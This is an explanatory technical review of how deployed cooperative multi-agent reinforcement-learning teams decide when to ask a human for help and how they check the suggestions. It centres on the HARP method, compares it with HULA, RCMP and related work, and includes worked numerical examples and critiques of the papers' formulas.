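# Human guidance for deployed multi-agent systems: when agents ask for help and how they check non-expert suggestions

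## Teams of trained agents and the people who help them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer-controlled agents, such as warehouse robots, search drones or soldiers in a video game, learn by trial and error to do a job together. Each agent acts on what its own sensors pick up, but the designers reward the team as a whole. Once deployed, the agents do the job for real and no longer learn. Eventually they meet a situation that their training prepared them for poorly, and a person may be able to help. Someone has to decide when the agents should ask for help and whether they should act on the answer, since the person may know the task less well than the agents do.

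*HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both when a whole team of agents should ask for help and how to check the suggestions it gets. The agents ask when a number computed from the team's own predictions jumps, and a learned network re-scores the person's proposal before the agents use it.

### What the agents learn

The standard description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains that at each time step, every agent picks an action using only local information. Each agent then receives a new observation, and the team receives one joint reward. The joint action is the list of all the agents' actions at one step, written $\mathbf{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for $n$ agents.

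The return is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the task, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the team earns rewards of 2, 0 and 10 over three steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is $2 + 0 + 8.1 = 10.1$. A Q-value is the return to expect, on average, after a given action in a given situation. For the team as a whole, in state $s$:

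$$Q(s, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, \mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{u}]$$

The agents learn only estimates of the true Q-values. A deployed agent has only its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions, not the full state $s$, so its estimate takes the form $Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$.

Agents are usually trained in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can see the full state and every agent's observations. Once deployed, each agent has only its own history. Value decomposition uses the extra information during training without depending on it later. The algorithm learns a Q-function for each agent, combines the individual values into a team value, and trains the whole system on the rewards the team earned. The simplest version, VDN, adds the individual values. QMIX, which is more flexible, passes them through a learned mixing function whose output never falls when an individual value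 rises. With both methods, the agents can choose separately, because if each takes the action with its own highest Q-value, the joint action has the highest team value.

HARP adds a layer of groups between the agents' individual values and the team value. It divides the set of agents $A$ into groups $g_1, \dots, g_m$ so that each agent belongs to exactly one group. It then aggregates the individual values within each group into a group value, $Q_g = \text{Aggregate}(Q_g^1, Q_g^2, \dots)$, and a mixer combines the group values into a team value.

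In a team of five agents, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form one group, and their chosen actions have Q-values of 1, 4 and 7. Agents 4 and 5 form the other, with values of 3 and 5. If the values are added, the group values are 12 and 8 and the team value is 20. Moving agent 3 to the second group changes the group values to 5 and 15, but the team value is still 20. Regrouping never changes the team value under addition, so a system that must tell good groupings from bad ones needs a more complex way to combine values, such as the learned networks HARP uses.

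Amato cautions that in a sum like VDN's, each $Q_i$ is technically a utility and can take any value as long as the total is correct. So if agent 3's value is 7 and agent 1's is 1, agent 3 does not necessarily have the higher expected return. This matters for any method that treats differences between agents' values as a sign of trouble.

The last component is the critic, a learned network that scores a situation, an action or a grouping by its expected return. Many methods use the critic only in training. HARP keeps one in deployment to score the groupings that people propose.

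### Why a trained team may still need a person

*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why even a well-trained agent can struggle. It may not observe enough of its surroundings, the effects of its actions may be uncertain, or the situations at deployment may differ from those in training. More training does not remove the first two problems, because an agent that cannot see round a corner still has to guess what is there, and a good action can still turn out badly by chance.

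Deployment can differ from training in many ways. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), lists changes in the number of agents, their objectives, the information available and the partners they work with. Such changes can severely hurt a team's performance. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) tested teams in simulated battles. Teams trained with two standard methods, QMIX and MAPPO, won almost every time against the opponent they had trained on, but their performance collapsed when that opponent changed its strategy.

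Kim and colleagues also tried training teams under more varied conditions. These teams won about 60% of battles under the conditions they had trained on and roughly 20% under new ones, and a module that inferred the current conditions from recent history narrowed the gap only slightly. Their own training method did better on unfamiliar opponents, so better training remains an alternative to human help. But a team that is already losing can't go back to the simulator first. The study involved no human help, so it doesn't show whether a person could have rescued the losing teams.

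### Feedback in training, help at deployment

Most earlier work brought people in during training. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a lay user rewards or punishes what the agent does, and the agent learns to predict those signals and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. COACH lets non-experts push an action up or down (steer more, brake less) while the agent learns. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deep networks. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) uses the same acronym for a different method, which treats human feedback as an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

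Agents in training can tolerate a good deal of bad feedback. With a simulated teacher, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues found that an agent that stored and reused its corrections learned more from advice with 20% mistakes than an agent without such a memory learned from perfect advice. In *M³HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of three agents to prepare salads in a cooking game. People watched recordings of the team and commented at most five times during training, and a language model turned each comment into an extra reward term. If the team then did worse on the original task, the algorithm reduced that term's weight. When the comments were useless (one reported that there was nothing to improve), the team ended up only slightly worse than it would have without any human input. Such comments test the method less severely than misleading advice would.

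During training, Wang and colleagues can find out that a comment was bad because thousands of further practice games follow it. A deployed team gets one attempt at a real task, so it has to check any suggestion before acting on it. But a bad suggestion at deployment does its damage only once and doesn't change the agents' networks.

The main argument for waiting until deployment to involve a person is that it saves labour. A person who supervises training must watch a great many episodes, most of them dull. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) considered the work so heavy and the slowdown so severe that they wrote programs to replace the human in their experiments. HARP needs no person during training. Hu and colleagues compare the helper to a football coach who stops the match to rearrange players who already know how to play.

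### What a person can offer, and how good it is

The most direct form of help is an action, such as moving left or attacking a particular enemy. Singi and colleagues use this form for a single agent, where it works well. For a team, the number of possible joint actions grows quickly. Five soldiers who can each move in four directions, attack any of six enemies or stand still have up to $11^5$, or 161,051, joint actions at every step. The same five soldiers can be divided into groups in only 52 ways, so choosing a grouping is a much smaller task for a person, and the grouping can stay in force for more than one step. HARP asks for both a grouping and the actions to go with it, so it requires more from the person than a grouping alone would.

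An operator helping a stuck robotaxi might set a waypoint, which is a place for the car to steer itself to, or answer a question, such as whether the lane ahead is closed. Answers are also the natural form of help for teams of language models. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) describes a team that can hand a problem to a human when its own discussion isn't enough. The researchers recruited 20 PhD participants as the experts and measured how well they solved the test problems alone before connecting them to the agents.

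Singi and colleagues define an expert as someone whose advice, if always followed, would achieve a satisfactorily high return. Abel and colleagues offer a finer scale, $\beta$, which bounds the difference between the person's private estimate $Q_H$ of how good each action is and the true value $Q^*$ of that action followed by the best possible play. A helper who always recommends the action they rate highest gives up at most $2\beta$ at that step, because they may rate the recommended action $\beta$ too high and the best one $\beta$ too low. An expert has a small $\beta$, while a non-expert can still offer suggestions but has a large or unknown $\beta$.

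In practice, nobody can compute $\beta$ for a deployed system, because that requires the true values, and anyone who had those would not need a helper. Wang and colleagues list confusion, limited knowledge of the field, and misreading either the agents' behaviour or the task as causes of bad advice. They also assume that the person starts out better than the agents. This is reasonable early in training, but much less safe once the agents have finished training, when they may outperform the person in most ordinary situations and need help only in a few unusual ones.

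One reason not to insist on experts is that their guidance is "expensive and rare", as Hu and colleagues put it. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a human bottleneck in robot training, where constant vigilance causes fatigue, delay and high cost. If deployed agents ask for help, people can watch them less closely, but someone competent must still be on call. Providing that cover is harder when one person is responsible for many machines, as remote staff are for robotaxi fleets.

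### The StarCraft benchmark

HARP's trials, like much of the research on cooperative teams, take place in a video game. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each unit on one side of a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II has its own agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent observes units within a distance of 9 and can shoot at those within 6, but it cannot tell a dead teammate from one out of sight. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory, and the main measure is the share of battles won. Many maps are named after their armies. In 5m_vs_6m five marines face six, in 8m_vs_9m eight face nine, and in 8m there are eight on each side. MMM gives each side one Medivac (a flying healer), two Marauders and seven Marines, and MMM2 adds one Marauder and one Marine to the enemy side. In corridor, six Zealots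 hold a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. Samvelyan and colleagues class 5m_vs_6m as Hard because winning it consistently takes precise control.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents on the original SMAC benchmark that received only their own identity and the time step, and these agents still did well on many maps. They failed completely on only four, including 5m_vs_6m and corridor, so at least those two require agents to observe the battle. Agents can succeed without observing because every battle on a map begins with the same units in the same places. A team that trains and plays on one map therefore meets little that is new at deployment, and a person who helps it there is mostly making up for limited sight or unfinished learning. The revised benchmark, SMACv2, draws new armies and starting positions for each battle.

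Samvelyan and colleagues also require each agent to rely only on its own observations during testing, without access to the full state or to what its teammates see. HARP's screen shows the human helper the agents' relative positions and health, so the helper brings in some of the information that this rule excludes. Win rates with and without human help are therefore measured under somewhat different conditions.

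### From measurement to action

Suppose five marines are fighting six while a person watches on a screen. At every step, the software measures some sign of trouble in the team's value estimates, and a rule called the trigger uses that measurement to decide whether to ask the person for help. If it does, the person looks at the marines' positions and health and makes a suggestion, such as moving marine 3 from the first group to the second and pulling it back. An acceptance rule then checks the suggestion. In HARP, the critic has to score the new grouping above the current one. If the suggestion passes, the marines act on it.

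An agent takes a measurement to decide whether it needs help, asks for it, receives a suggestion, checks the suggestion, and then acts. Each step can fail separately, so an agent that asks at the right time can still misjudge the suggestion it receives. Singi and colleagues omit the check because they assume an expert whose advice is always worth following.

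## Variance of return as a sign that one agent needs help

HARP's trigger grew out of HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), a single-agent method from Singi and colleagues. A HULA agent asks an expert for an action when its return variance is high, meaning that the return from its current situation could differ widely between attempts. The idea is that an agent that might do very well or very badly has more to gain from a good action than one whose attempts all end in much the same way.

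An agent that is certain to fail has no variance in its return, so it never asks for help, even if an expert could improve its result a great deal.

### How HULA learns the variance

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For the return, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = M - Q^2$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return, which many learning algorithms already estimate. HULA adds an estimator for $M$, the expected square of the return (its second moment).

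The agent learns both by recursion, which means working out the estimate for one step from the estimates for the next. The return is the reward for this step plus the discounted return from the next step, $R = r + \gamma R'$. Squaring it gives $R^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r R' + \gamma^2 R'^2$, and taking averages gives

$$M = r^2 + 2\gamma r Q' + \gamma^2 M'$$

Primes mark values at the next step, where HULA assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value. After each training step, HULA moves its estimate of $M$ slightly towards the right-hand side. It stores the estimates in a table for small environments and uses a neural network to produce them for larger ones.

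Suppose an agent receives a reward of $r = -1$ for a step, and the next state then yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, so that $Q' = 5$ and $M' = 50$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $Q = -1 + 4.5 = 3.5$ and $M = 1 - 9 + 40.5 = 32.5$. The variance is $32.5 - 3.5^2 = 20.25$. Computing the variance directly gives the same result, because the two possible returns, 8 and −1, are each 4.5 from the average, and $4.5^2 = 20.25$.

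The update that Singi and colleagues print omits the factor $r$ from the middle term, leaving $2\gamma Q'$. In the example, this raises the variance to 38.25. It would also give a variance of 36 to an agent certain to get 10 after the same step, when the true variance is zero. An agent using the printed formula would therefore tend to ask for help where it expected to do well. The variances from the experiments mostly resemble the true ones, so the mistake is probably in the paper, not the code.

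The recursion is much older than HULA. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, traces the variance formula to Sobel (1982). HULA computes the variance by subtraction, which can go wrong because $M$ and $Q$ are separate estimates with separate errors. If the estimate of $Q$ in the example drifted up to 6 while $M$ stayed at 32.5, the variance would be −3.5, which is impossible. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) avoids the subtraction by giving the variance its own recursion.

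### Deployment and the grid-world tests

At every step of deployment, the agent computes the variance and compares it with a fixed threshold $\epsilon$. If the variance is at least $\epsilon$, the agent asks the expert for an action and executes it. Otherwise it takes its own best action. (In the paper's introduction, the agent asks when the variance falls below the threshold, but the algorithm does the opposite.) The agent never asks if $\epsilon$ is very high and asks at every step if it is very low. Singi and colleagues tried many values in between and plotted the return against the number of expert calls.

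The researchers tested HULA in small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal. In the trap world and the shortcut world, the agent knows exactly where it is, but its chosen move works 45% of the time, and otherwise it moves in a random direction. In the third grid world, the agent sees only the 5×5 patch of cells around it, and some places look identical. To find the true variance of return in each state, the researchers ran the trained agent repeatedly without help. They then checked how many of the states with the highest true variance were also ranked highest by HULA.

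They also trained a competing agent that treats calling the expert as one more action. Because the expert is always right, this agent would learn to call at every step, so they penalized each call during training. With a larger penalty, the agent calls less often.

| World | Overlap with true top 5 | Overlap with true top 10 | HULA's return against the penalty-trained agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 80% | 80% | Similar |
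| Shortcut | 20% | 60% | Lower |
| Limited view | 80% | 70% | Higher with more than two and up to eight calls, similar with more |

The overlap scores are coarse because each state in the top five counts for 20 points. In the shortcut world, HULA found only one of those five states, a shortfall that matters most for an agent that can make only a few calls.

HULA has a great advantage over penalty-trained agents because it needs no expert during training. In the slippery worlds, each penalty-trained agent made about 70,000 expert calls while it learned. A person who took ten seconds to answer each call would need more than 190 hours. Changing the penalty also means training again, whereas a single HULA agent can serve any budget with a change of $\epsilon$. In the shortcut world, the researchers found no penalty that trained an agent to finish the task with two calls.

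The penalty-trained agent still earned a higher return than HULA where a shortcut ran through uncertain cells, because it had learned that help would come. The shortcut is risky for an agent on its own. HULA plans its route as if it will always be alone, so it goes around the uncertain cells, while the penalty-trained agent heads for them and calls the expert when it arrives. Return variance can help an agent time its requests along a route it already takes, but it can't identify a better route that only works with help.

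The slippery worlds also overstate the value of expert help, because the expert's moves never slip. An agent can easily learn the best moves on these maps by itself, so the expert mainly contributes moves that are sure to work. A remote operator would be using the robot's own motors, so those moves would slip too. The limited-view world is closer to real assistance, because the expert can see the whole map and the agent can't. HULA's advantage on a small budget in that world is therefore better evidence for the method than its result in the trap world.

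In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) have since built a benchmark for the same problem, also using simulated experts. The agent trains without an expert and has to decide at test time when to hand over control.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

An agent can be unsure of its return because the outcome depends on chance, as on a slippery floor (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the agent has had too little experience to predict the outcome (epistemic uncertainty). More training reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

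Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out the usual way to separate the two for a robot's actions. The same formula works for returns. If $\theta$ stands for any one of the models that fit the agent's experience, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta])$$

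The first term is the variance that each model predicts, averaged over the models. The second is the variance between the models' mean predictions. Suppose two models both predict a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The first term is then 25 and the second is zero. If one model instead predicts a return of 10 with certainty and the other predicts 0 with certainty, the first term is zero and the second is 25. The total is the same, but in the second case more experience would resolve the disagreement between the models.

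HULA has one estimate of $Q$ and one of $M$, so its variance approximates the first term. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already built a method around the second. Their algorithm, RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice), gives one neural network several output layers, called heads, each of which estimates the Q-values separately. The heads start out with different random weights and can learn from different samples, so at first their estimates differ. As experience accumulates, they converge. For each action, RCMP computes the variance of the estimates across the heads, and then averages over the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$:

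$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Var}_i\big(Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the estimate from head $i$. If $\mu(s)$ is high and an adviser is available, the agent follows the adviser's action. Da Silva and colleagues used five heads and fixed thresholds of 0.11 in a grid world and 0.1 in the video game Pong.

RCMP agents ask for advice during training. In the grid world, RCMP tied for the best performance with importance advising, where the adviser steps in when its own values for the best and worst actions are far apart. RCMP used less advice and did not require the adviser to watch the agent all the time. In Pong, RCMP did better than importance advising, again with less advice. In both games, it stopped asking once the heads agreed, before using all the advice it was allowed.

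In training, the agent learns from what follows the advice, so the heads' estimates converge and it gradually stops asking for help. If the network no longer changes after deployment, the estimates will differ just as much the next time the agent reaches the same state, and it will ask again.

### When each signal misleads

In Da Silva and colleagues' grid world, an agent next to a hole has a 25% chance of falling in whatever it does, so an adviser bound by the same rules couldn't reduce the risk. The reward is −1 for falling and 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent is also one step from the goal, its expected return is 0.5 and the variance is 0.75. HULA would ask for help there if its threshold were below 0.75. Five well-trained heads would all estimate a value near 0.5, so RCMP would rightly not ask for help.

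The opposite can happen in HULA's limited-view world. Suppose two junctions look identical to the agent, and turning left returns 10 at one and 0 at the other. If the agent meets both equally often, well-trained heads will all value a left turn at 5. Because they agree, RCMP doesn't ask for help, although someone with a map could say which junction this is. HULA does ask, because it computes a variance of 25.

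Disagreement between heads can also cause needless requests for help. For example, one head might value two actions at 10 and 8, while another values them at 4 and 2. The variance is high, at 9 for each action, but both heads give the first action the higher value. If that action is the better one, advice would not change the agent's choice.

Return variance is least reliable as a sign that an agent needs help when the world has changed. An agent that has crossed the same bridge a thousand times and always earned 10 has learned $Q = 10$ and $M = 100$, so its variance is zero. If the bridge is then damaged, the networks may still give outputs close to the ones they learned, and the agent would then cross without asking for help. RCMP's heads might give different estimates for the damaged bridge, but this isn't guaranteed, because they share most of one network and much of the same experience.

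Whether help is useful depends on what the helper can see and control, so the two kinds of uncertainty don't reliably show when a helper can fix the problem. The usual classification counts a hidden car at a junction as chance, since training can't reveal it, but a person watching another camera may see the car easily. Neither HULA nor RCMP measures what the helper can see or control.

### Which kind should trigger a request?

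Some recent methods use both signals. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated cars to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. A car takes advice from a rule-based driving program when either its return variance or the disagreement between its heads is unusually high. The variance covers only the worse part of the predicted range of returns, so a chance of an unexpectedly good result doesn't prompt a request.

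In fairly dense traffic, the best version completed 74% of crossings, compared with 67% for a car trained without advice. The same trigger brought no improvement when each piece of advice lasted only one step, but it helped when the car followed the expert for five steps at a time, so the gain depended heavily on how the car used the advice. None of the reported comparisons removes one of the two signals, so they don't show which mattered more.

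Abouelazm and colleagues also tried return variance on its own after training. The car had no one to ask for help, so it braked to a stop whenever the variance passed a set level. This raised the success rate from about 74% to 76%, a small change compared with the variation between runs.

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) adds the two kinds of uncertainty together. Its trained agent crosses a frozen lake full of holes. The agent runs its network 100 times with random parts switched off, measures how uncertain its choice of action is, and consults a language model if the total passes a fixed threshold. The help brought no consistent improvement on maps of the size used in training, but on unfamiliar sizes the combined system reached a reward of 0.95 out of 1. That pattern fits the view that help is most useful where the agent lacks experience, but the total doesn't show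 which kind of uncertainty prompted the useful requests. The chance part also differs from HULA's because it measures the spread of the agent's action probabilities, so an agent with two equally safe paths would score high on it.

Lee and Har compared the two kinds more directly, as warnings that a robot arm was about to fail. They measured lack of knowledge by making small random changes to the weights of the robot's network and checking how much the resulting actions differed. They measured chance by sampling several actions from the unchanged network. They scored each signal by how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across 12 sets of altered simulated tasks, changing the weights scored 0.866 on average and sampling scored 0.814.

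In a test with a real arm and a cup of an unfamiliar colour, a detector that measured how unusual the robot's internal representation of the scene was outperformed both signals, scoring 0.948 against 0.862 and 0.803. In simulation it scored only 0.736, since a robot can often succeed in unusual surroundings. So lack of knowledge was the better warning in these tests, but the best way to measure it varied with the task. The researchers called in no helper, so the scores measure how well each signal predicts failure, not whether a person could have prevented it.

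Predicting trouble from disagreement can also require a lot of human help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. When the robot asked for help based on disagreement among an ensemble of policies, a person had to act for 16% of the steps in the cup task and 26% in the block task, compared with 6% and 5% under the paper's own method. The ensemble version even needed a person to act for a larger share of the steps than a setup in which someone watched throughout and intervened at will, although that comparison leaves out the time spent watching.

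Yuan and colleagues' robot predicts the results of ten possible actions, and a vision-language model checks them against the instruction. If more than one result seems acceptable, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the user meant. If none does, it asks the person to take over. The researchers argue that variation between movements is a poor reason to ask, because there may be many good ways to grasp a cup. This objection applies less to RCMP, which compares value estimates from its heads, because two different movements that work equally well should have similar values.

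The laboratory behind HULA has moved in the direction that Yuan and colleagues criticise. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) applies a threshold to a measure of uncertainty in a robot that learns by imitating demonstrations. The measure rises when the robot's network points towards several different movements at once, or when its direction is noisy. In trials, the method needed fewer interventions than other learned methods and achieved better results. A split between movements can occur when the robot must commit itself, but also when the choice is harmless. Like HULA, the method assumes that the human's help will work.

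The kind of uncertainty may matter as much for what an agent asks a person to do as for when it asks. In a survey on AI prescribing, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 71% of clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options when the uncertainty came from chance, and 15% wanted the system to make no recommendation. When the system lacked knowledge, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) advises sending ambiguous texts to human reviewers and training the classifier further on cases it hasn't learned. A deployed agent no longer learns, so it may need a person's help with both kinds of case.

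The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty research on language models, notes that some definitions of epistemic uncertainty measure how much the plausible models disagree, while others measure how many remain or how far the case lies from the training data. If only two plausible models remain, and one predicts 10 with certainty while the other predicts 0 with certainty, the uncertainty is large when measured by disagreement but could be small when measured by the number of models left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision at hand and the loss that a wrong choice would bring. A deployed agent would then ask for help when an answer is likely to lead to a better action, whatever the source of its uncertainty.

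### The trouble with fixed thresholds

Whichever signal the agent uses, someone has to set the threshold above which it asks for help. Variance depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward multiplies the variance by four, so a threshold that suits one task may be useless in another. Abouelazm and colleagues add that the typical size of the uncertainty is unknown in advance and changes as an agent learns. They compare each new value with a chosen percentile of recent ones. This solves the problem of scale, but a car that asks above the 90th percentile will ask on roughly one step in ten even when nothing is wrong, and if conditions get steadily worse, the threshold soon rises too.

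A threshold can't make a weak signal reliable either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined language models that place pieces in a joint task with a human helper. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would catch 57–68% of the wrong placements, but would also flag 41–48% of the correct ones.

The right threshold also depends on how reliable the adviser is, so it cannot be set from the agent's uncertainty alone. Monteiro and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each language model that gave advice. Most of the mid-sized models were so unreliable that the agent did best with a threshold above 0.9, which kept requests rare. With the largest model, the best threshold on one map size was 0.12, and the agent asked for help at almost every step. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) instead trains the rule for when to ask, using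 predictions of whether help will be useful. In simulation, this rule outperformed a threshold.

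## How a group of agents decides to ask

HULA measures how uncertain a single agent's return is. In a team, each agent has its own value estimates, and HARP reduces these estimates to one number by comparing the agents within each group and then comparing the groups. The result depends on which agents share a group, so HARP has to form groups before the team can decide whether to ask for help.

### Select and kick

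HARP adapts its grouping method from GoMARL, which Zang, He and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automatic Grouping for Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. GoMARL starts with all the agents in one group. A small network turns each agent's history into weights, which set how strongly the agent's Q-value affects the value of its group. A penalty during training pushes all the weights towards zero, so only useful ones stay large. If an agent's weights are close to zero, its Q-value barely affects the group value, which Zang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent belongs in a different group.

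At regular intervals during training, the algorithm moves the agents with low weights to the next group. Agents that leave the last group start a new one. Agents don't move back to a group they have left, but others can follow them. For example, if agent 1 leaves the original group and agents 2 and 3 leave it later, all three may train together.

HARP uses a group's average weight as the threshold:

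$$\tau_g = \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{i \in g} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of agent $i$ and $|g|$ is the number of agents in group $g$. HARP moves every agent with a weight below $\tau_g$ to the next group, then repeats the test there. GoMARL moves an agent only if its weight is below 70% of the average. Suppose the five agents in a group have weights of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.2. The average is 0.92, so HARP moves agents 1 and 4. GoMARL's cut-off is 0.644, so it would move only agent 4.

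As printed, HARP's rule removes agents whose weight is below their group's average. At least one weight is below average unless they are all equal, so the rule would nearly always remove an agent. Yet on three of the six StarCraft maps, the agents that Hu and colleagues trained ended up in a single group. Hu and colleagues probably used a condition that they left out of the paper, such as GoMARL's lower cut-off or a limit on opening new groups.

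Some evidence suggests that groups learned this way are useful. In the corridor battle, GoMARL put two Zealots in one group and four in the other. The pair drew most of the enemy away and died, which gave the other four time to kill the rest. When Zang and colleagues gave each agent its own group, or split the team into equal halves, the team learned less efficiently. With everyone in a single group, it learned quickly, but results varied widely between runs.

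The weights reflect how much each agent contributes to its group's value, not how similar the agents' values are. Two agents with very different Q-values can both have high weights and stay in the same group, so a wide spread of values within a group isn't necessarily abnormal.

### The group variance

At deployment, the team loads the grouping it learned. At every step, HARP then computes

$$\mathrm{Var} = \alpha \sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{a \in g} \big(Q_g^a - \overline{Q_g}\big)^2 + \beta \, \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \big(Q_g - \overline{Q}\big)^2$$

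$Q_g^a$ is the Q-value of agent $a$ in group $g$, and $\overline{Q_g}$ is the average Q-value of the agents in that group. $Q_g$ is the value of group $g$ as a whole, $\overline{Q}$ is the average of the group values, and $|G|$ is the number of groups. The $\alpha$ term adds up the within-group variances of the agents' Q-values across all groups, and the $\beta$ term is the variance between the group values.

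Suppose a pair of agents has Q-values of 4 and 6, and a trio has 5, 5 and 8. The pair's average is 5, and each value is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. The trio's average is 6, and the squared distances of 1, 1 and 4 give a variance of 2. Adding the two variances gives a within-group part of 3. HARP computes the group values with a learned network, but this example uses the averages instead, 5 and 6. Each is 0.5 from their midpoint, so the between-group part is 0.25. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the group variance is 3.25.

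HARP compares this number with the last ten, and the agents ask for help if it is higher than all of them. If the last ten were 1.1, 0.9, 1.4, 1.2, 2.0, 1.7, 1.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9, the agents would ask for help because the new number is higher than 2.6. If one of the ten had been 3.4, they would continue without help.

The grouping affects the total. If the same five agents were all in one group, their variance would be 1.84 instead of 3.25, even with the same estimates. The formula also sums the within-group variances rather than averaging them, so ten groups with a variance of 1 add 10 to the total, while two such groups add 2. After a person regroups the team, the next few comparisons will therefore be between totals from the new and old groupings, unless the software clears the queue.

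Hu and colleagues advise using both parts of the formula when the agents are of the same type, and putting more emphasis on the between-group part when they are of different types. This makes sense because a healer and a rifleman may have different Q-values in an ordinary battle, so a difference between them is a poor sign of trouble. Hu and colleagues give no values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

When both parts count, HARP also normalises each one using its recent values, though the paper doesn't give the formula. Some adjustment is needed because the two parts can have very different scales. If the group values in the example were sums instead of averages, they would be 10 and 18, and the between-group variance would be 16, partly because one group has an extra member.

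With a single group there is no other group to compare it with, so the between-group part is always zero and $\beta$ has no effect. This happened on the MMM map, where a mixed team of a Medivac, Marauders and Marines ended up in one group. The advice for mixed teams would put most of the weight on the between-group part even though it can't change, and if $\alpha$ were zero the agents would never ask for help.

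Computing the group variance also requires a communication link. Each agent can choose an action from its own Q-values, but a program has to collect the whole team's values at every step to calculate how far apart they are.

### Disagreement between agents is not uncertainty about the outcome

Hu and colleagues' "variance of group return" measures how far apart the agents' estimates are at one moment, so it isn't the variance of a return. HULA's measure concerns the spread of possible results.

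Suppose a team of five is equally likely to earn 20 or 0, and every agent correctly estimates the expected return as 10. The return variance is 100, but the group variance is zero if the group values also agree. Now suppose the outcome is certain, but one agent in a pair has a Q-value of 9 and the other has 1. The return variance is zero, but the variance within the pair is 16.

If every agent expects the same poor result, the group variance is also zero and no agent asks for help. For example, the variance is zero whether five marines in a group all have a value of 2 because they are about to lose or all have a value of 18 because they are about to win.

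Differences between the agents' Q-values are hard to interpret because the agents share one reward, so no agent can expect a higher return than another. The Q-values may differ because the agents see different parts of the battle, but Amato's caution about VDN implies that they may also differ because training happened to divide the team value unevenly.

In the earlier example, the two agents had values of 4 and 6. Lowering all of the first agent's Q-values by 3 and raising all of the second's by 3 would not change either agent's choice of action or the sum of 10, but the values would become 1 and 9, and the variance would rise from 1 to 16. Different training runs could produce either pair of values. HARP uses learned networks instead of a plain sum, but it is still trained on the team's reward, which gives no direct evidence of what each agent's value should be.

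Comparing the new total with recent ones removes part of this problem, because a constant gap between two agents raises both. But a larger gap still makes the signal more sensitive to the same change. For example, if the higher value in each pair rises by 1, the variance increases by 1.25 for the values 4 and 6, but by 4.25 for 1 and 9.

There is still a good argument for looking at disagreement. If a marine on the flank comes under fire and its teammates can't see the attackers, its Q-value may fall while theirs stay the same. This raises the group variance, and a person can help by pulling that marine back or sending others to support it. Regrouping works well for trouble that affects some agents more than others. A death may also make the variance spike, because a dead unit can only do nothing, so its Q-value may change abruptly, and the formula as printed still counts it. Regrouping can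 do less about that.

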